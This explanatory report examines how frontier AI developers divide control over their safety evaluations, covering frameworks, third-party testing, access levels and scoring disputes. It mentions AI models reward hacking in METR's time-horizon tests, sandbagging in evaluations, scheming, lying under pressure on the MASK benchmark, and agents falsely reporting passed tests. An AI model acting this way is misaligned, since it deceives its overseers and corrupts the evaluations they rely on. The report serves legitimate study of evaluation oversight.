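# Which powers over their own safety evaluations frontier AI developers retain

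## How a frontier safety evaluation works and the four powers within it

A frontier safety evaluation tests whether one of the most capable AI models could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. Frontier developers, the companies that train such models, run much of this testing themselves. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it."

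Control over a test consists of four powers: choosing what to test (scope), deciding how to test it (design), holding the results (evidence) and giving the verdict (scoring). A developer can give up one and keep the rest, so readers learn little from an outside tester's involvement unless they know which powers that tester had.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt such policies, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed no policy for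 six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The survey picks out nine common elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
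| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The frameworks cover testing less consistently than safeguards. METR found no elicitation commitment from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA, and without one, a low score may only mean that the testers made little effort to bring out the model's ability. The counts describe the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and frameworks change quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists five new versions between February and July 2026.

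Developers report the findings in two other documents. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the developer ran before release. A risk report presents the developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a part on misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend). That part presents its argument as eight numbered claims, followed by limitations and an overall assessment.

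Developers' internal safety teams do part of this work. Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do the rest. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators by autumn 2026, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

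### Choosing the model and the risk

Before anyone tests whether a developer's new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, somebody has to decide that this risk deserves a test. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey cover biological weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code.

Somebody also has to choose which version of the model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one model, both released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users. A test of Fable measures the safeguards along with the model, so a test of Mythos comes closer to measuring what the model itself can do. Timing also matters, because a developer may change what the system can do by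 adding web search or other tools months after a test.

Even "novice" needs a definition, because developers differ on who counts as one. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience". A trial with engineering graduates might therefore test Anthropic's threshold but not G42's.

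*Scope power* is the power to decide which models, risks, settings and moments to test, and whether outsiders take part. Different parties can hold parts of it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the UK AI Security Institute in late 2024, describes how the institute chose its own risk areas, mainly by their potential for harm. The institute could not decide alone when to test an unreleased model, because only the developer could provide it. OpenAI has tried to shape outsiders' choices more directly. In September 2026 it published four areas and seven principles that it wants safety assessors to work to, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

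### Writing and running the tasks

Evaluators cannot responsibly ask a novice to build the weapon, so they use stand-ins. The AI Security Institute describes the trade-off between speed and realism in these stand-ins.

- Automated question sets are the quickest. A language model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote, and the testers check its grades against those of human experts. The institute warned against drawing strong claims from such tests alone.
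- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and probe for dangerous help, either along a fixed scenario or towards an open-ended goal. This goes deeper but covers less ground, and testers usually try each scenario only once.
- A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, on tasks that resemble steps of the dangerous work but do no harm. If 30% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second, the uplift is ten percentage points.

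The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take days, and move to slower methods, which can take several weeks, if the tests found something worrying. It acknowledged that a false negative in the automated tests could prevent the slower methods from being used.

Small decisions within each method can change the result. The result of an uplift study depends on how long participants have, whether they have a reason to try hard, and which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI's threshold compares the model with tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's assumes a baseline without generative AI. A study that let the comparison group use last year's chatbot would probably find less uplift from the same model.

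The content of the tasks matters as much. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, points out that a quiz on pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. It suggests checking whether the questions, for instance on laboratory protocols, capture the steps that experts regard as the real bottleneck. Testers must also draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. They can refine prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks or break through its safeguards. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much as a well-motivated attacker might. Testers will overestimate the model's abilities if they tune it on the same tasks they later score, so the institute kept the two sets apart.

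*Design power* is the power to decide the tasks, methods, effort and model access used in a test. The Forum cites METR and Apollo Research as examples of outsiders that bring their own methods, METR for autonomous AI research and Apollo for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. But if evaluators can access a model only with all its safeguards on, they will learn much more about its refusals than about the abilities behind them, even if they can ask it anything.

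### Keeping the transcripts

*Evidence power is* the power to decide who sees a test's raw results and the developer's internal data, and what may be published. The raw results include transcripts, grades and notes on what went wrong. The internal data includes material that no outside test produces, such as staff criticism of the safety case and records of how the developer trained the model.

The power to see evidence and the power to publish it can belong to different parties. In 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen of its questions. METR had better evidence than the public, but its view of internal material still depended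 on what Anthropic supplied.

### Declaring the result acceptable

*Scoring power* is the power to turn test results into a verdict, such as that a risk is low or that a model has not crossed a threshold. It does not include marking answers right or wrong, which is part of a test's design. If the uplift in the novice study is ten points, for example, whoever holds scoring power decides whether that amounts to "significant" help.

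The AI Security Institute wanted to eventually define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. This would leave less room for judgement after the tests. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 framework that it could not yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been crossed, and it relies on argued cases instead.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1, one of its newest models, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. That left the harder question of whether the model could replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires, and Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not. Anthropic made both judgements itself. On the risk from automated AI research, METR supplied evidence by running tests, but Anthropic still made the judgement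 and reported that the findings were consistent with it. A reviewer can also publish a competing judgement, as METR (2026) was free to do when it assessed the February report, but that does not by itself change the developer's decision.

### From kept to ceded

Each power can stand in one of four ways.

- *Kept*: the developer alone has it.
- *Shared*: the developer exercises it jointly with someone else, for example by agreeing the task list with an evaluator.
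- *Delegated*: the developer lends it and can take it back. A biosecurity firm that writes the tasks under a contract the developer can end has delegated design power.
- *Ceded*: the developer cannot take it back. If a law obliges a company to give a regulator its transcripts, the company has lost its control over whether that regulator sees them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, has likewise ceded the choice of who tests that model from then on.

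Delegated and ceded powers look identical as long as results are good. Suppose an evaluator tests nine of a developer's models and finds nothing alarming. The tenth model worries the developer's own staff, and the developer doesn't invite the evaluator to test it. The public record then contains nine accurate, favourable results, and few readers will notice that a tenth is missing. If the developer had ceded the choice of models, the tenth test would have gone ahead. A tight launch schedule would leave the same gap, even if the developer acted in good faith. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to go easy on the model it is testing.

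How useful a favourable result is depends on how likely it would have been if the model were dangerous. The more easily a developer can withdraw a power when trouble appears, the less a clean record helps distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

Promises in a company's own framework, however sincere, belong on the delegated side. In its framework, which it calls voluntary, Anthropic aims to submit risk reports to credible, independent reviewers, but it can amend that text and did so repeatedly in 2026. A power also adds no evidence until somebody uses it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from the company's management, can request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to both The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

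### What "third-party testing" can mean

Developers and journalists use "third-party testing" for arrangements that divide the four powers very differently. In an in-house test, the developer's staff do the work and the developer keeps all four. Hiring a few biologists to help write questions changes little about this division. The Frontier Model Forum calls such help "supplementation" and describes it as extending the internal team.

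A contracted red team attacks the model for the developer, typically by trying to get past its safeguards. Its members use their own techniques, which gives them some design power, but they may not be free to discuss their findings. Sherwood News reported, in an article on the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o, that red-team members usually sign nondisclosure agreements covering certain specifics of the weaknesses they find.

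In an independent evaluation, an outside evaluator uses its own methods and reaches its own findings. It may work by invitation before release or without one afterwards. Gray Swan, a private evaluator, writes its own benchmarks, runs them on new releases and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The November 2026 entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon gives a 6.2% chance that a single attempt to extract help with biological weapons breaks the safeguards. The figure does not measure whether that help would be of any use to a novice.

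Someone reviewing a developer's own report starts from the developer's existing work. The reviewer may rerun selected tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or check the reasoning from results to conclusion. These checks catch different faults. The Forum notes that a review of methods will miss errors in how someone ran the test, and that a review of the whole argument relies on documents describing the intended design, which may differ from daily practice. OpenAI lists methodology reviews, independent evaluations and probing by subject experts as its three forms of outside collaboration. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's newest arrangement places staff from four organisations inside the company as "embedded assessors", and safety researchers complained that this fell well short of the access OpenAI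 had promised.

An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for any formalised process of evaluating a model. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it requires a standard that the developer can fail to meet. Audits in this sense are hard to carry out, however. The Forum wrote in 2025 that frontier capability evaluations lacked technical standards, and the AI Security Institute had earlier judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

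Contracts vary, but the powers usually fall roughly like this:

| | Scope | Design | Evidence | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Contracted red team | Kept | Shared | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Independent evaluation, by invitation | Kept or shared | Delegated, except for model access | Shared | Kept; evaluator may publish its own findings |
| Review of the developer's report | Kept or shared | Kept, unless the reviewer reruns tests | Shared | Kept; reviewer adds an opinion |
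| Audit | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Shared or ceded | Auditor decides whether the developer meets the standard |

Readers often cannot tell which row describes a given evaluation. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, from developers and outside organisations, on how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the testing. Seventeen gave no information on how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and thirteen gave none on the access and resources they had. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that omits these details may still describe a good test. The newest report dates from February 2025.

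## Who chooses what is tested

The power to choose what is tested covers five decisions: which version of a model to test, for which risks, in which setting, when and how often, and whether outsiders take part. Developers describe how they will make these decisions in their frontier safety frameworks, which they write and can amend. Who can change the rules therefore matters as well as what the rules are.

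The table shows who makes each decision under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with section numbers in brackets. "The Trust" is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders who oversee the framework.

| Decision | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
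| Model version | All public models (3.1) | Every frontier model planned for release, and major updates; the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases (3.2) |
| Risks | Anthropic chooses, with four risks as a minimum (1, 3.3) | Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models (2.2) |
| Setting | Internal models too, if Anthropic judges them significantly riskier than those already covered (3.1) | Internal agents too, if they substantially advance capability (3.2) |
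| Timing | A risk report every three to six months (3.1) | Automated tests before each covered release (3.3) |
| Outsiders | Must review the risk report if two conditions hold, or if the Trust asks (3.6) | Test if OpenAI thinks it warranted, available and feasible (5.2) |
| Amendment | Board approves, in consultation with the Trust (4) | Leadership decides; the board can reverse it (Appendix B) |

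Executives make the main decisions at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group.

### Which model, and where it runs

Developers leave themselves the most discretion over internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company. Anthropic must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Otherwise, it must cover an internal model only if it determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed. OpenAI will test a model partway through development if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before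 release.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, "in some cases", internal ones, but for internal models it covers only the risk that they get around human oversight.

A dangerous model can do harm before anyone releases it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company slowed its training that summer because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, rather than on every run in which a model could use tools. For models above a certain capability, it now requires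 monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

Developers also decide whether an updated model is different enough to need new tests. Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Longer reasoning accounts for part of that gap, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the update.

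When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short document on a model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the public had access to a frontier model for a week before Google published any evaluation of it. Google may well have tested the model properly, but people outside the company could not verify that.

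### Which risks

OpenAI measures three kinds of capability in every covered release: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join this list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability with a test.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
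- The harm is not already possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The second criterion is sensible for planning tests, but it means a risk can stay off the list because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of capabilities that need more research, including deliberately underperforming in tests, undermining safeguards, and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

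A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how such a gap can matter. OpenAI classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, and critics argued that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It said that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. The framework partly supports OpenAI, since it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but it lists the safeguards for large-scale internal use without that condition. On OpenAI's reading, a company can avoid these safeguards because it lacks a robust test for long-range autonomy.

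Anthropic requires its risk reports to cover at least four threats: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Cyberattacks are not a separate item on this required list, although they are one of OpenAI's three categories. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to its models' strengths.

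A developer that names a risk does not necessarily test for it either. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's newer document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories and sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the company argues there that monitoring after release may handle this risk better than evaluations before release.

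### When, and how often

Between its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, so Anthropic decides when the 30 days begin.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its most capable models. Every six months it decides whether to update its report on them. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves OpenAI from updating a report that will soon be out of date, but launches are often delayed.

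Fixed intervals can also lead to worse tests. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had used the extra days to improve elicitation. In the next version of the policy, it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a deadline it has just missed.

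METR has tried scheduling evaluations independently of product launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time of the assessment, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This gives a developer less opportunity to choose a convenient model or moment, although the developer can still decline to take part.

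### Whether to invite outsiders

OpenAI promises outside evaluation "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". Its example of a reason for deeper testing is a result in its own capabilities report, which rests mainly on automated tests. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, outside evaluators who might have found it may never test the model. OpenAI attaches similar conditions to outside tests of its safeguards.

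This wording still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, applies the *Preparedness Framework* to the company's newest model and links to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to "evolve" the framework and said it intended to involve external organisations. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices in late September. In the newer governance document, which is looser, OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" input from external experts.

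Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if it concludes that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. This requirement is a check on what Anthropic withholds from the public version, but a report published in full can still omit a risk. The Trust can request a review whether or not these conditions hold. These review rules do not oblige Anthropic to let outsiders test a model, and it promises external evaluations only "as appropriate".

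Companies sometimes invite outside assessors when no rule requires it. OpenAI's embedded assessors come from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or human control during training, evaluations and internal use. They will work under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

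Transluce's staff have six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Outsiders can therefore question OpenAI's choice of tests as well as the results.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it. He shared the complaint, however, that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. In the previous section's terms, OpenAI has delegated some scope power for a few months but has not ceded it.

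### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new text and a record of the differences by the day the text takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the governance document, and the company must publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days of making it. Neither company needs approval from a regulator or an outside evaluator to amend its text.

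Anthropic used this freedom most visibly in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative could be a costly slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

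His argument deserves some weight. A strict rule that a company enforces on itself gives it a reason to test less or to read the results generously, so a looser rule might produce more honest testing. But a company that can loosen any rule when it becomes burdensome has not really bound itself. Amendments can also add oversight. Anthropic used one, version 3.2 of April 2026, to give the Trust its power to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

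### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much twelve companies had committed to in their written safety frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, and recorded quotations from its framework and their reasoning for each score.

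Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from not following practices that at least one developer already follows.

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on set categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and three others mentioned a related role. Stelling and colleagues found no such role in the other eight frameworks, which include those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept a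 promise.

The study grades written commitments, so a company that tests carefully but writes little about it would score badly. The criteria follow a proposal by some of SaferAI's own researchers, and other experts might weight them differently. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study appeared, so its 34% score is for the old version.

### xAI's limit on lying

A numerical threshold looks harder to evade than a phrase like "as appropriate". In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted one for MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. According to Gallagher, the rule barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

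One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a reported MASK score of 71.9%. If this figure is the share of cases in which the model lied, as Gallagher's account implies, it was far over the limit. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" and also places it "just below the threshold". Those two descriptions fit together only if 49% is the rate of lying, since the rule limits lies.

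xAI's explanation has some merit. Developers use a coding model mainly to write and change software, and a test built around false statements may be a poor measure of how well it does that. Gallagher replies that coding models often act with less supervision than chatbots, so a tendency to deceive could matter more. A coding agent that falsely reports that its program passed every test can do real damage. xAI had set the limit and also decided which models it covered. Even if it was right about the benchmark, the exemption would have been more convincing if xAI had written it into the framework before it had a failing score.

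### Should developers choose?

Developers have a good claim to some of this power because they often see new risks first. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and immediately tightened its monitoring, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding publicly. An outside body working from a fixed list of tests, without access to the unreleased model, could not have reacted as quickly.

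Testing is also expensive, and nobody can test every model for everything. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it trained them further itself to see whether an attacker could make them dangerous that way. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, and even the review took several weeks. A developer that had to commission a full outside test of every risk in every version would have less time for the most worrying risks.

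When a developer decides not to run a test, outsiders have almost nothing to examine. Critics could challenge xAI over its coding model's MASK score, but they would have had no score to dispute if xAI had decided in advance that MASK was irrelevant to coding models and skipped the test. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing it performed for major releases, but this need not include the tests it considered and rejected. Anthropic goes a little further by promising to publish its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

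The fact that developers see risks first is a reason to let them add tests, but a much weaker reason to let them remove tests or exempt a model once they have seen its results. An outside body could therefore keep a minimum list of tests that only it could shorten, while developers remained free to test for more. Because the cost argument still applies, the list would have to be fairly short, or outsiders would have to be allowed to review the most expensive tests instead of repeating them.

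## Who designs the tests

A minimum list of tests would achieve little if a developer could satisfy it with weak ones. Two teams can test the same model for the same danger and report very different scores because one gave the model better tools or more computing power, or marked it more leniently. Developers often let outsiders make these choices, but they keep control of the model, so they can weaken outsiders' tests, whether or not they mean to.

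### How design choices change a score

The computing budget alone can greatly change a test's result. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. When it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported much weaker performance. Even the higher score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because performance was still improving at the largest budget.

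Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving important information during a long session. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would underestimate the model and might not realize it.

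Evaluators also want to compare models, so they can't always build the best harness for each one. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take a person. A 50% time horizon of two hours means METR predicts that the agent will succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. METR gives different models the same tasks and a small set of standard harnesses. This makes the comparison fair, but it may not show what a model could do with a harness built for it.

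Someone also has to decide which successes count. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A low success rate can mislead readers too, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success. Suppose an attack works once in fifty attempts and each attempt costs $20. The success rate is only 2%, but an attacker could expect to succeed for about $1,000.

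The choice of baseline can make similar results sound alarming or reassuring. OpenAI's o3 model beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, as METR (2025) noted in its review of OpenAI's testing of the open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (OpenAI, 2025) compares gpt-oss with other models. Even after OpenAI had trained gpt-oss further to bring out its most dangerous abilities, it scored below o3 on the company's internal tests. On biological benchmarks, it matched or slightly exceeded the best existing open-weight models. That comparison helps to show how much danger the release would add, but gives little indication of how dangerous such models already are.

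### What evaluators can establish with different access

Outside evaluators often have only days with a new model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Evaluators can have anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

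Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The last column below follows from what each level leaves out.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning) and minimal information | That a dangerous ability or a way past the safeguards exists, if the tests find one | Whether a low score reflects a real limit, and whether the developer's own tests were sound |
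| AL2 | Grey-box access (some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next token) and substantial information | More precise scores, and likely blind spots in the developer's tests | What the model could do after an attacker trained it further |
| AL3 | White-box access (full internal data and the ability to train the model further) and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate estimate of the risk, including from a modified model | Whether the model has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test |

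If a model answers none of an evaluator's questions about growing a dangerous virus, the evaluator may not know whether it lacks the knowledge, has refused to share it or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, removes most of the refusals, and reading the model's written reasoning may reveal sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues treat both methods as possible under black-box access, so a test with that label may be fairly good or very poor.

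Grey-box access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who can read only its outputs may need thousands of attempts to notice, while one who can see its token probabilities can estimate directly how likely that answer is. With white-box access, an evaluator can also retrain the model, as someone who stole it might, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

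Evaluators can already examine open-weight models this closely without asking the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluation reports with no company involvement, all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights. But downloading a model doesn't reveal how its developer trained or tested it, so evaluators still lack much of the information that AL3 includes.

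Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update and AL2 for a significantly more capable model. AL3 might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results, which could include much of current testing. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that it ran most evaluations in-house but that input from external evaluators contributes to its launch decisions. Yet Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators across the industry often get only black-box access.

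### Three ways to divide the design work

OpenAI gives outsiders the most freedom when it asks them to apply their own methods. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested GPT-5 for risks including scheming, offensive hacking and help with planning laboratory work. METR contributed its time-horizon evaluation, and SecureBio contributed its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI gave the evaluators early versions of the model and some results from its own tests. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology could test the model with and without safeguards, and several other groups could read its reasoning. The evaluators designed their own tests, but OpenAI chose which versions of the model they tested and which of its own results they saw.

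OpenAI kept much more control over the gpt-oss tests in 2025, doing the retraining itself and asking outsiders only for a review. It argued that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure to find out whether an attacker could push the larger model to the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk. Under the review guidelines, suggestions from METR and the other reviewers had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed suggestions about safeguards.

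METR read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, o4-mini. It then made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI had partly addressed.

Some of these recommendations noticeably improved the test. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on protocols containing deliberate errors to prepare it better for the test. ProtocolQA was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a small change in its design could help decide whether a later model counted as High.

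METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but did not share them. OpenAI also chose the question that METR helped it answer, and it did not ask METR to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases it.

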